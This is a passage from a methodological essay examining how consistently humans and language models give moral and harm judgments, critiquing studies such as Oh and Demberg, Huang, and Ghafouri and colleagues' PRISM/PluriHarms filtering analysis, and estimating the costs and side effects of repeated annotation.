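Two human reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten dilemmas. Both found that the rewrite kept the central conflict in all 100, and 94 passed both reviewers' overall assessment. The reviewers were much less reliable at spotting unintended changes. One found them in 19 texts and the other in 8, but their overall rate of agreement implies that only one text was on both lists. Their check is therefore weak evidence that nothing morally relevant had changed.

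The last three rows of the table are not directly comparable with the first three because they come from 100 original dilemmas split equally among four baseline verdicts. In the full collection, more than half the verdicts blamed the other party, and those verdicts were the most stable. The 55% for open questions is also doubtful, because another model sorted the free-form replies into verdicts. In a check of 59 replies, that model agreed with each of two human raters only about half the time.

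### When a preference comes from the layout

A poorly balanced test can make a model appear to have a preference it doesn't have. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) identifies this problem in an earlier study by Kazuhiro Takemoto, who had presented Moral Machine scenarios to language models. The program that generated the scenarios had distributed the groups unevenly between "Case 1" and "Case 2". In about 75% of the age scenarios, choosing Case 1 meant sparing the older group.

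A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore have seemed to spare older people 51 percentage points more often than younger ones, purely because of the layout. The human preference for sparing the young is about as strong.

Oh and Demberg generated balanced scenarios and tested Mistral-7B, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and two versions of OLMo. The OLMo models chose Case 2 at least 95% of the time, whoever was in it, so they now showed almost no preference on many attributes. The larger models still had some preferences, but these often differed from the ones Takemoto had reported.

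The researchers then gave four of the models each scenario in 16 forms. They swapped the labels or the scenarios, replaced "Case 1" and "Case 2" with letters, and made small changes to punctuation and wording. Llama 3.1 70B gave the same answer in all 16 forms for 12.6% of scenarios, and the other three models did so for 0% to 1.3%.

This is a very strict test. A model that departed from its usual answer 12% of the time, regardless of the form, would also give 16 matching answers for only about 13% of scenarios. Oh and Demberg don't report repeating identical prompts, so their results don't show how many of Llama 3.1 70B's changes came from the wording. Randomness can't explain the largest effects, though. Mistral-7B was apparently choosing by position, since it changed 78% of its answers when the two scenarios swapped places and labels, but only 10% when the labels alone were swapped.

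*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) did not counterbalance its answer options, so option A always favored the larger, younger or higher-status group. To check whether this mattered, the researchers subtracted 5 or 10 percentage points from every share of A answers, and no pair of countries changed places. But subtracting the same amount from every score can't reverse their order and can only create ties at zero. The check would therefore have missed a bias that was stronger in some scenarios than in others.

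### Are newer models more consistent?

Newer models seem to give consistent verdicts across some paraphrases. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5 on ten pairs of reworded scenarios. Every model gave matching verdicts on at least nine pairs, with or without extra reasoning. Ten pairs are too few for a precise estimate, and Madur wrote the scenarios without having other people validate them.

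Zhang (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, reports that adding emotional but irrelevant images or stories could shift models' judgments by more than 30%, even in clear-cut scenarios.

Order also still matters. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.2, pairs of short stories and asked which violation was worse. Each story described a violation of one of seven moral principles, such as loyalty or fairness. They used six sets of stories and tried to work out from the answers how each model ranked the principles.

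When the researchers reversed the order within the pairs, the ranking changed in 26 of 30 cases. This standard is also strict, since swapping two neighboring principles counts as a change, but some changes were much larger. In one set, physical harm fell from first to sixth place in Grok's ranking. Averaging over all sets and both orders gave four of the models neat and very similar rankings, but for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the individual sets' rankings. They ran all five models without reasoning, and turning it on might have changed the results.

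In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) looked for the causes of such inconsistencies by querying ten recent models more than 1.3 million times about 20 dilemmas. Huang asked the models whether they approved of an action and, separately, whether they opposed it. A consistent respondent who says yes to one question should say no to the other. Huang also varied the order of the answer options and replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B.

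On a scale from −1 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of −0.91 towards "no", which came mostly from the word itself and partly from its position. GPT-5.6-Luna seemed almost unbiased with "yes" and "no", at −0.08. But with neutral labels, it leaned towards the affirmative answer by 0.42, whichever letter stood for it. A bias towards the word "no" may have hidden this tendency. Claude Opus 5 with maximum reasoning had only small biases of every kind, but Huang did not find that newer models were generally less biased.

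Huang avoided a fixed answer format by letting models state their decisions freely and having another model record them. Two recording models from different families agreed on 99.3% of the decisions that both scored. This worked far better than van Nuenen and Sachdeva's sorting of open replies, probably because Huang asked models to choose between two courses of action.

### What researchers can use with people

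Much of this method would also work for human labels. A dataset builder could write several templates for each item, show the options in both orders, and have reviewers check the rewordings. *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026) systematically reworded 550 sentences, using 27 gender and pronoun variants of each. The fragility study also repeated items with identical wording, and paraphrase checks on people need such repeats.

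The main difficulty in testing people this way is memory. A model can answer all six forms of a MoralChoice scenario within minutes without any answer affecting the others, but a person would recognize the scenario by the second or third form. Researchers would therefore have to spread the forms over several weeks or give them to different people, with the drawbacks described earlier.

A model's repeated answers are also easier to interpret than a person's. If the model stays the same and each question starts with an empty context, a changed answer can't result from learning or reflection since the last one. The answers are then also independent, as the conversion formula given earlier assumes.

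How consistently a model answers a repeated question depends partly on temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are. Researchers can make a model repeat itself almost perfectly by lowering the temperature, even if a small change of wording would reverse its verdict. Consistent answers are therefore weaker evidence of a stable judgment in a model than in a person, and rewording and reordering are the more important checks.

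### Consistent models and untested labels

A model's score can be misleading if the model is tested for consistency but the annotators are not. If each label is a single answer and annotators depart from their usual answers 15% of the time, a model that always gave the usual answer, regardless of wording or order, would score only 85%, as with the models of kidney choices. On the other 15% of items, random guessing would do better, because it would match half the labels.

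The problem is probably small for the clear scenarios in MoralChoice. All three annotators agreed on 90% of them, so two randomly chosen annotators agreed about 93% of the time, and on average annotators should agree with themselves at least as often. Labels for more controversial items could be much less stable.

The asymmetry also makes it hard to say whether models are less consistent than people. Oh and Demberg conclude from the changed answers that the models aren't capable of moral reasoning in dilemmas. Most people would fail a similarly strict standard, since only 5 of the 52 participants in the second kidney study never changed an answer. But Oh and Demberg also cite research in which models reacted to typos and other changes that don't normally affect people.

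A fair comparison would give people and models the same versions of each dilemma. For the Reddit dilemmas, researchers could ask people to judge the original story and, two weeks later, either the same story again or the third-person version. If people changed their verdicts much more often after reading the third-person version than after rereading the original, the models' sensitivity to point of view would look less like a defect specific to models.

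## PRISM and PluriHarms: what removing inconsistent annotators changes

Many AI developers train their models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the first model learns to give answers that the second scores highly. The ratings are supposed to express people's preferences, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that they often may not. They searched two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, for people who had rated the same or nearly the same thing twice. They report that removing the more inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of its prompts.

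### Two datasets without planned repeats

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Of these, 1,396 held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants typed their own prompts, some on topics they chose freely and others on topics they chose because the topics reflected their values or were controversial. Up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a number from 1 to 100, which participants could not see. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, giving two answers at each turn for the participant to rate.

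Repeats in PRISM arose by accident, when someone typed the same prompt again, such as "Hello", or when two model responses on the same screen were identical. Ratings of identical responses on one screen can show how precisely someone uses the slider, but not whether their judgment stays the same over time.

*PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) asked 100 people in the United States to imagine an AI assistant answering a prompt helpfully and accurately, and to rate the potential harm from 0 to 100. Each person rated all 150 prompts in random order, with no repeats.

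Some of the prompts in PluriHarms resemble each other because of how the researchers made them. A language model wrote 11 versions of each of 5,692 starting prompts, rising in steps from harmless to clearly harmful. An algorithm then picked 150 of the resulting 62,612 prompts, favoring the middle of the range and taking at most two versions of any starting prompt. Two similar prompts are therefore probably versions of the same starting prompt that differ in harmfulness by design, rather than paraphrases.

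### What counted as inconsistent

Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They compared these lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical texts and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The cutoff for treating two prompts as similar was 0.9 for PRISM and 0.7 for PluriHarms, which has no pairs with a similarity of 0.8 or higher. A similar pair counted as inconsistent if the same person's scores for the two prompts differed by at least 15 points.

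| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs rated by the same person | 683 | 673 |
| Scores at least 15 points apart | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |

Both counts include many ratings that are not inconsistent in any ordinary sense. In PRISM, the models gave identical answers in only 65 of the 136 pairs. In the other 71, participants gave different scores to different answers, as the task asked them to.

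The same problem probably affects another of the paper's figures. Ghafouri and colleagues report that the typical PRISM participant was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs, which is hard to reconcile with 19.9% overall. The 56.4% seems to come from a much larger pool described in an appendix, which has 43,933 similar pairs, 55% of them inconsistent. According to Kirk and colleagues, PRISM contains 42,306 comparisons between different models' answers to the same opening prompt. That is close to the size of the larger pool, so the pool probably consists mostly of these comparisons. If so, the 56.4% mostly reflects participants liking some answers better than others, not inconsistency.

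The 673 PluriHarms pairs come from seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged the two prompts equivalent in three of these seven pairs. In the other four, they expected one prompt to seem more harmful, for example because it asked for more graphic detail or concerned younger children.

| Difference between the two scores | Equivalent prompts | Prompts expected to differ |
|---|---|---|
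| 15 points or less | 199 | 255 |
| More than 15 points, in the expected direction | – | 106 |
| More than 15 points, in the opposite direction | – | 31 |
| 16 to 30 points | 35 | – |
| More than 30 points | 47 | – |

These counts use the definitions in the paper's appendix. The main text defines the groups differently, but far more than 240 pairs would be at least 15 points apart under its definitions.

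About 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" pairs come from people who noticed a difference that the researchers considered real. Without them, about 113 pairs still differ unexpectedly by more than 15 points, which is 17% of the total instead of 36%.

### Are the equivalent prompts equivalent?

The 47 large differences on equivalent prompts are 16.7% of the 281 pairs of ratings, and they are the paper's best evidence that wording affects harm judgments. They are unevenly distributed:

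| Subject of the two prompts | Average ratings | More than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

One annotator rated the two reactor prompts 100 and 0. But the average ratings also differ by 14.9 points, and random inconsistency would have left them about the same. Three of the four pairs that were supposed to differ had smaller gaps, between 5 and 7 points. Many annotators evidently saw a difference between the reactor prompts. This could be a framing effect, but one prompt openly mentions ignoring alarms, while the other presents the aim as getting more power from the reactor, so readers may have imagined a saboteur in one case and a reckless operator in the other.

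The app prompts are not clearly equivalent either. One asks how a security researcher would find weaknesses without exploiting them, and the other asks for detailed steps on behalf of someone studying the subject. Ghafouri and colleagues expected a stated protective purpose to make a prompt in the self-injury pair less harmful, so the promise not to exploit the weaknesses should matter here too. The two Goldman Sachs prompts ask different questions, one about executives in general and one about the chief executive, and are equivalent only in that both are harmless.

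Even if the paraphrases had been perfect, some people would have given different ratings, and without exact repeats we can't tell how many. If each rating had a random error with a standard deviation of about 15 points, around 17% of identical repeats would differ by more than 30 points. That would account for the whole result even if wording had no effect. An error of this size is plausible for a slider with 101 positions and example prompts only at the two ends.

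Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a small survey in which 15 people rated two pairs of reworded harm prompts. Two people (about 13%) changed a rating by 15 points or more. The sample is too small to settle anything, and the 13% figure is hard to reconcile with the reported average shift of 17.7 points per pair.

### Four explanations for a changed rating

The paper's main idea is that unstable ratings have different causes and that developers should handle each cause differently. It draws on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that when people were asked the same political questions again, many gave answers that had little relation to their earlier ones. Converse concluded that these people had no real opinion but answered anyway, and such answers are called non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguished non-attitudes from three other kinds of response and applied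 the distinction to 44 cases in PRISM. In each case, someone had given scores at least 15 points apart to the same answer from the same model to the same prompt.

| Category | Meaning | Recommended treatment | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no preference but answers anyway | Drop or down-weight | 25 (57%) |
| Constructed preference | The person forms a view on the spot, from whatever comes to mind | Ask better questions, interpret cautiously | 14 (32%) |
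| Measurement artifact | The person misread the text or misunderstood the task | Fix the task or screen annotators | 4 (9%) |
| Genuine preference | The person has a real view, though it may not be settled | Use for training | 1 (2%) |

One participant rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues called this a non-attitude because they could not think of any preference that would explain it. Another participant gave ratings of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers called this a constructed preference because such an answer can seem balanced or evasive.

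The researchers assigned the categories by interpretation, considering the type of content, the quality of the answer, the pattern of scores, whether standards of evaluation might conflict, and whether someone could plausibly have a preference about such content. They acknowledge that they could not observe participants' thoughts and that other researchers might classify some cases differently.

They nevertheless think the categories are supported, because all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, were non-attitudes. This is largely circular, because they had used the type of content to classify the cases. The evidence would be better if the categories predicted something else, for example that people skip the supposed non-attitudes when given a "no opinion" button.

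The 44 cases are also weak evidence about moral judgment, because only four involved value-laden content. The researchers classified three of these as constructed preferences, one as genuine, and none as non-attitudes.

The cases also don't show how often people contradict themselves, because pairs with smaller differences had already been excluded. Kirk and colleagues looked at accidental duplicates without excluding small differences. They found, coincidentally, also 44, mostly identical answers from closely related models on the same screen. The median difference was 1 point, the mean was 5.8, and at least three quarters differed by less than 7 points.

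Some of the cases that Ghafouri and colleagues describe as ratings on different occasions may also come from a single screen. In one, a participant thanked the model for its advice and gave two scores, 100 and 50, to the same long reply about investing. The model probably produced two identical answers for that turn, which the participant saw together, since the participant is unlikely to have typed the same sentence twice and received exactly the same reply each time.

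The rating of 50 is also suspicious. Four of the paper's nine examples from PRISM include a rating of exactly 50, which participants would rarely have chosen by chance because they could not see the numbers. If the sliders started in the middle, some participants may have moved one and left the other alone, which would make all four cases measurement artifacts. The researchers classified two as non-attitudes, one as a constructed preference and only one as an artifact.

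In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues treated differences in the unexpected direction as signs of non-attitudes, reasoning that no coherent set of values could produce them. But some of these judgments may be sensible. About 11% of annotators rated the self-injury question with a protective purpose as clearly more harmful than the neutral one, perhaps because they suspected that the stated purpose was a pretext. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent and which should seem worse, and the paper recommends independent validation.

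The categories also leave out learning. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), an annotator rated a set of images again after six months, and the two rounds agreed moderately (weighted kappa of 0.54). The researchers examined the changed ratings and concluded that the annotator had become more sensitive to errors in how the images represented people.

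### How the filter scored annotators

One would expect the filtering experiment to remove people who contradicted themselves on similar prompts, but Ghafouri and colleagues used a different score. Three language models sorted the 150 prompts into 36 themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and a label counted only if all three agreed. For each annotator and each theme with at least five prompts, the researchers calculated:

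inconsistency ratio = variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme / average variance of equally many of the annotator's ratings chosen at random

A ratio near 0 means the annotator rated everything in the theme similarly, while a ratio of 1 means those ratings varied as much as a random selection of that annotator's ratings.

This measures how much someone's ratings vary across different prompts, not whether they would rate the same prompt the same way again. PluriHarms contains prompts at many levels of harm, so a careful annotator should give different ratings to prompts on the same theme. Someone who rates every prompt about privacy as equally harmful would get a better score than someone who rates stealing data as more harmful than protecting it.

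Annotators with lower ratios also rated prompts as more harmful. The correlation between the ratio and the average rating was −.65, and the half with the lower ratios rated prompts 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases labels towards permissiveness, rather than only adding random noise.

The way the score is calculated could produce this correlation by itself, because people who rate near the top of a scale have less room to vary. Dividing by each annotator's overall variation reduces this problem but does not remove it, because someone may reach the top of the scale in some themes and not in others.

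Suppose there are five prompts on a serious theme and five on a mild one, and every serious prompt is worse than every mild one. A strict and a lenient annotator agree completely on the order of the prompts. Each gives 90 to prompts above their own cutoff and 10 to the rest, and would give the same ratings a week later.

| Annotator | Serious theme | Mild theme | Average rating | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
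| Strict | 90, 90, 90, 90, 90 | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 50 | 0 |
| Lenient | 90, 90, 10, 10, 10 | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 26 | 0.84 |

Neither annotator ever wavers, but the lenient one looks much less consistent because the cutoff falls in the middle of a theme. A filter based on this score would remove the lenient annotator for having different standards. This example doesn't prove that the real correlation arose in the same way. Permissive annotators may also waver more, but only repeated items could show that.

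The ratios also seem to depend more on the themes than on the annotators. In the researchers' statistical model, differences between themes account for about half of the variation in the ratio, and differences between annotators for about a ninth. One would expect this if some themes contain a wider range of prompts than others. The ratios formed a continuous range, with no separate group of bad annotators, and most annotators' ratings varied less within themes than a random selection would.

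### What happened to the verdicts

The filter removed the half of annotators whose ratio was above the median. The paper's closing discussion describes this as removing "only the most inconsistent annotators", which suggests a much smaller group. For each prompt, the researchers then repeatedly drew five people at random and recorded whether a majority rated it above 50. They did this separately for all annotators, the more consistent half and the less consistent half.

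The more consistent half of the annotators gave a different verdict from the full group on 17 of the 150 prompts, and the less consistent half did so on 11. The reported 18.6% is apparently the sum of the two, which is 28 prompts, or 18.7%. But a developer who applies the filter keeps only the more consistent half, which changes 17 verdicts, or 11.3%. The 28 prompts are better understood as those on which the two halves disagree with each other.

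Removing the less consistent half of the annotators raises the average rating by about 6.6 points, not the 13.2 points the paper describes. The 13.2 points is the difference between the two halves, and the average of all annotators lies midway between them.

Removing annotators at random would also have flipped some verdicts. If the share of people who consider a prompt harmful were spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the dataset, dropping a random half of 100 annotators would reverse the majority on about 4% of prompts, or 6 of 150. The figure would be higher if many prompts divided opinion almost equally, and Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts. The filter probably changed more verdicts than random removal would have, but not by as much as the headline figure implies.

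Most of the 17 changes presumably went from "not harmful" to "harmful", since the remaining annotators were stricter. A model trained on the filtered labels might refuse more requests. Whether that is an improvement depends on how cautious the model should be, which can't be determined from annotators' consistency.

Strictness in PluriHarms also varies with people's backgrounds. Li and colleagues found that annotators with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings, while men and more educated or more liberal annotators tended to give lower ones. Removing permissive annotators could therefore change which groups the labels represent. But Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits explained little of the variation in the inconsistency ratio. Their analysis included only 97 annotators, so it could rule out large differences between groups but not small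 ones.

Other researchers have based their filters on actual repeated judgments. For *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), participants chose suitable actions for a robot in various social situations, and judged 20 of the 1,800 scenarios twice. The combined result gave more weight to people whose choices were more stable. This keeps everyone in the dataset and does not penalize people who are lenient both times.

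In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of AI responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They were less consistent when they had originally found one response only slightly better, so the paper tested models only on comparisons in which people had found one response much better. This removes answers instead of people, but it also removes the difficult comparisons, so good results on the rest are weak evidence of how a model handles difficult ones.

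### Replies to objections

Ghafouri and colleagues anticipate several objections, including that random errors cancel out when developers combine many ratings. They reply that systematic errors do not. For example, the 14.9-point gap between their two reactor prompts remained after averaging over 91 people. If the prompts are equivalent, collecting more ratings of the same wordings would only have given a more precise estimate of the bias.

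Another objection is that statisticians can already model noise that varies between annotators and items. The reply is that none of these models distinguishes a person with no preference from one whose preference depends on the context, and that the errors lean towards permissiveness. The distinction is worth making, but the PRISM cases show that two conflicting ratings are rarely enough to tell which kind of person gave them. The claim about permissiveness depends on the inconsistency ratio, so it has the same problems.

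They also consider whether careless annotators could explain the results, but answer that people who passed attention checks were inconsistent too, and that inconsistency depended on the content and wording. In PluriHarms, Li and colleagues had excluded the 8 of 108 participants who failed any of three checks, but so few checks can't detect occasional lapses over 150 prompts.

The paper responds to the objection that repeated annotation costs too much by arguing that even a few repeats would be useful. It concedes that human ratings may become less important as developers find other ways to train models, but expects them to remain central to safety training and evaluation. It leaves open how common these problems are in the datasets that developers actually use.

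Above all, they did not train a model on the filtered ratings, and they describe the benefit of filtering or weighting as an open question. To answer it, a researcher could train one reward model on all the ratings, another without the inconsistent annotators, and a third without an equal number of randomly chosen annotators. As with the Twitter and Reddit corpora, the researcher should filter the training ratings but not the test ratings.

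## The price of repeats and paraphrases, and what a filter removes

Whether repeated annotation is too expensive depends mostly on what the repeats are for. Suppose a team wants labels for 10,000 short moral items and assigns five annotators to each. At 10 seconds per judgment and $12 an hour, the 50,000 judgments take about 139 hours and cost about $1,670.

Keswani and colleagues paid their participants $12 an hour. Ten seconds per judgment is realistic for simple items, since participants in the second kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues took 7.5 to 9.8 seconds on average to judge the repeated pairs. Long stories would take several times as long and raise every figure in proportion. The figures also leave out platform fees and the work of writing and reviewing paraphrases.

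| Design | Judgments | Pay | Extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone judges each assigned item once | 50,000 | $1,670 | – |
| The same, with layouts counterbalanced across people | 50,000 | $1,670 | $0 |
| Repeat 5% of judgments | 52,500 | $1,750 | $83 |
| Repeat every judgment | 100,000 | $3,330 | $1,670 |
| Show everyone two wordings in two orders | 200,000 | $6,670 | $5,000 |

Counterbalancing across people requires no extra judgments, because the software shows different layouts to different annotators. Five people can't divide evenly between two layouts, so three will see one and two will see the other. The team should vary which layout gets the extra person so the imbalance cancels out over the whole dataset.

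Repeating a small sample is a cheap way to estimate average self-agreement. 800 independent repeats cost about $27, and if the true figure is 75%, they give a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 800), or 1.5 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is then 3 points.

Real repeats are not fully independent, because some annotators are more consistent than others. Suppose 50 annotators provide 50 repeats each, and differences between annotators account for 5% of the variation in whether answers match. The 2,500 repeats are then equivalent to only 2,500 / (1 + 49 × 0.05), or about 725, independent ones under the standard formula for clustered samples. The margin is still about 3 points, but the team would learn more from a few repeats from each of a larger number of annotators.

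A 5% sample shows how stable the labels are on average, but not which ones are unstable. If the team picks the repeats at random, 77% of the items will have no repeats. To filter individual labels, the team has to repeat every label that the filter might drop, which doubles the cost.

Boerstler and colleagues think that asking once can be enough when 80–90% stability is acceptable or when there is good reason to expect clear preferences. For policies as serious as kidney allocation, they recommend repeating the difficult questions.

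### Keeping people for another session

The table's figures are for a study in which every participant returns for every session. In the larger kidney study, 1,410 people took part and 1,227 passed all the attention checks. The analysis covers the 404 of them who completed at least three sessions, or 29% of all participants. Only 318 completed at least four sessions, and 132 (9% of all participants) completed all five. The smaller kidney study kept a larger share. Of the 82 people recruited, 52 gave enough answers for the analysis and 29 (35%) answered everything.

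Researchers still pay for sessions that participants complete before dropping out. A session of 60 choices at 10 seconds each takes about 10 minutes and costs $2 per person. If each of the 1,006 people not included in the larger study's analysis completed just one session, the researchers paid about $2,000 for answers they didn't analyse.

Early answers are less of a waste in an ordinary labelling project, because they still serve as labels. But if only half of the first answers are repeated, roughly as in the text-labelling experiment that kept 16 of its 30 annotators, a team that needs 50,000 pairs of answers has to collect 100,000 first answers. This raises the total cost from $3,330 to $5,000.

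Repeating items within one session avoids most of this. The annotators in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* judged 41 or 42 pairs of texts in each round. Three of these, about 7% of the work, were repeats that appeared at least 12 items after the original. Across eight annotators, 16 to 19 of 24 repeats got exactly the same rating as the original, depending on the question.

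With only 24 repeats, however, the margin of error is 17 to 19 points before allowing for differences between annotators. Such repeats also overestimate how many labels would stay the same after a week, because the interval is short and annotators can remember their earlier answers.

### What "keep it if both answers match" does

Suppose the team pays to repeat every item and keeps a label only if the annotator gives the same answer both times. How this filter affects the dataset depends on the mix of items. In this invented example, 70% of items are clear, and annotators give their usual answer 98% of the time. Another 20% are close calls, where they give it 75% of the time. The remaining 10% are coin flips, where they have no usual answer. The table shows what happens to 10,000 labels if repeated answers are independent.

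| Kind of item | Before filtering | Two answers match | Three answers match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear (98%) | 7,000 | 6,726 | 6,588 |
| Close call (75%) | 2,000 | 1,250 | 875 |
| Coin flip (50%) | 1,000 | 500 | 250 |
| Total | 10,000 | 8,476 | 7,713 |

The two-answer rule removes 1,524 labels (15%), of which 750 are close calls, 500 are coin flips and 274 are clear. The other half of the coin flips remain, because two coin tosses match half the time. They make up 6% of the filtered data and look the same as settled judgments.

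On the other items, both clear ones and close calls, the share of labels that differ from the annotator's usual answer falls from 7% to 1.6% after filtering. Nearly all the remaining exceptions are close calls on which someone gave the unusual answer twice. The price per surviving label rises from 3.3 cents to 7.9 cents because the team pays for two judgments and then discards some of them.

Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009), in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, worked out the same problem for agreement between people. In their model, annotators always agree on easy items and toss coins on hard ones. They thought this was a reasonable first approximation because people in their work on metaphors had withdrawn some of their own labels when asked again after four to eight weeks.

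If two annotators agree on 900 of 1,000 yes/no items, then under the model up to 125 of the agreements could be coin flips, at 95% confidence, or 14% of a supposedly clean dataset. To be 95% confident that at least 95% of the agreed labels are free of coin flips, a team could have at most 33 disagreements. The same reasoning applies when one person is asked twice. For each coin flip that a repeat exposes, one should expect another to go unnoticed.

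A third presentation reduces the surviving coin flips from 500 to 250, but the filter now removes 23% of all labels, including 412 clear ones. Only labels that passed the first repeat need a third answer, so the full set of 50,000 labels requires about 42,400 more judgments and costs another $1,410.

The team could also use the third answer as a tie-breaker, asking again only when the first two answers differ and keeping whichever answer the annotator gave twice. This takes about 7,600 more judgments and costs about $250. On the clear items and close calls, 3.6% of the labels would still differ from the usual answer, compared with 1.6% after filtering and 7% originally. Tie-breaking removes nothing, so all the coin flips would remain, each with a label that looks like a majority decision.

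Repeats are more informative when the team pools them by item. Suppose the team keeps an item only if at least four of five annotators repeated their own answers. If each item is equally difficult for all five, this rule keeps 99% of the clear items, 38% of the close calls and 19% of the coin flips. It separates them much better than a rule applied to one annotator at a time, and the judgments cost the same. But the kidney studies suggest that a close call for one person can be easy for another, so the separation would be less clean in practice.

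Requiring the same answer to two wordings in two orders is stricter still. Even if neither wording nor order had any effect, the filter would remove 28% of the labels in the example, because people sometimes change their answers anyway. With real paraphrases, it would also remove answers from people who noticed a genuine difference between the wordings.

### How filtering changes the remaining answers

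A filter shrinks the dataset and also skews the labels that remain. On a close call where people choose Patient A 75% of the time, 56% of pairs of answers will be A twice and 6% will be B twice. Once the filter drops the pairs that disagree, A has 90% of the labels. A model trained on them would learn that the choice is more one-sided than people find it.

The filter also gives more influence to decisive people. Suppose half the annotators care only about years of life and choose Patient A 98% of the time. The others are torn between several considerations and choose A 40% of the time. Together they choose A in 69% of first answers. The filter keeps 96% of the decisive group's labels but only 52% of the others', so A's share of the remaining labels rises to 76%. Dropping whole annotators for inconsistency can skew the labels in the same way, as it may have done in PluriHarms.

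Removing difficult items also makes it harder to learn how people weigh moral considerations. Boerstler and colleagues point out that difficult choices are the most informative about where a person's judgment tips from one option to the other. If Patient A would gain more years of life and also has more dependents, nearly everyone will choose A, whatever weights they use. To learn how many years a dependent is worth to someone, researchers need pairs in which one patient would gain more years and the other has more dependents, and these are the pairs on which people waver.

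Beigman Klebanov and Beigman instead want to remove hard items from test sets, because nobody can determine the correct label and a system's score on them is therefore partly luck. In their example, where up to 125 labels are hidden coin flips, two equally good systems could differ by as many as 35 correct answers, or 3.9% of the test, by chance. They still consider hard items valuable for developing a theory. For moral data, this suggests removing unstable items from a right-or-wrong test but keeping them, with all their answers, in the dataset that researchers use to study moral judgment.

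### What gets through

An annotator's answers can match without being sound. Someone who misunderstands the instructions in the same way each time passes every repeat. If 5% of the clear labels in the example rest on such a misunderstanding, their share of the dataset rises from 3.5% before filtering to 4.0% afterwards, because the filter removes unstable labels and leaves most of the stable mistakes. A prejudice that an annotator applies consistently has the same effect.

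Labels also pass the filter more often when annotators remember their first answers. If annotators copy 40% of their first answers from memory, 70% of the coin-flip labels will pass instead of 50%.

Swapping the sides on every repeat catches annotators who always choose the option on the left. If the software places the options at random instead, half of their repeated answers will match and pass the filter. A check on the whole group may miss this habit because opposite habits in different people would cancel out. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) reports that people who compared two AI responses showed no overall bias towards the first or the second, but individual annotators could still have had one.

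### Training only on strong preferences

A dataset from October 2026 shows how much data developers may discard after a small repeat check. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people compared two AI responses to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. The AI wrote one response with access to personal information about them and the other without it. Participants could call either response much better or slightly better, or call them about the same. After removing incomplete and careless work, the researchers had 821 judgments from 87 people, of which 673 were preferences and 148 were ties.

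Ten participants repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response in 51 of them, or 68%.

| Original answer | Same response preferred again | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |

Because slight preferences were less consistent, the researchers trained and tested their model only on strong ones. This left 291 of the 673 preferences, or 43%.

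The difference between 73.9% and 58.6% could easily be chance. If strong and slight preferences were equally stable, a gap of at least 15 points in either direction would appear about 17% of the time in samples of this size. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −7 to 37 points, and even that is too narrow because it treats the comparisons as independent, although they came from only ten people. The researchers would have needed about 150 repeats of each kind, four times the total they collected, to detect a true difference of 15 points reliably.

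It is still plausible that slight preferences are less stable, since the kidney studies, which had many more answers, found the same pattern for close calls. But the 75 repeats can't show that slight preferences are too unstable to use. The 58.6% is also further from guessing than it looks, because participants could answer "about the same" on the repeat, which counted as a failure to prefer the same response. Someone who chose at random, with ties as common as in the main data, would have preferred the same response only 41% of the time.

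A rough calculation suggests what the discarded labels might have been worth. When a learner is looking for small effects, the information in a label shrinks in proportion to (1 − 2τ)², where τ is the rate of departures from the usual answer. By the conversion formula given earlier, this is equal to:

2 × self-agreement − 1

The result is 0.48 for strong preferences and 0.17 for slight ones. A slight preference would then carry about a third as much information as a strong one, and the 382 discarded labels would carry about as much as 140 strong ones. Keeping them would have increased the information in the remaining 291 labels by nearly half. The formula ignores ties and the two percentages are very uncertain, so the true value could be much higher or close to zero. Training one model with the slight preferences and another without them, then testing both on the same strong preferences,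 would show how much the slight ones add.

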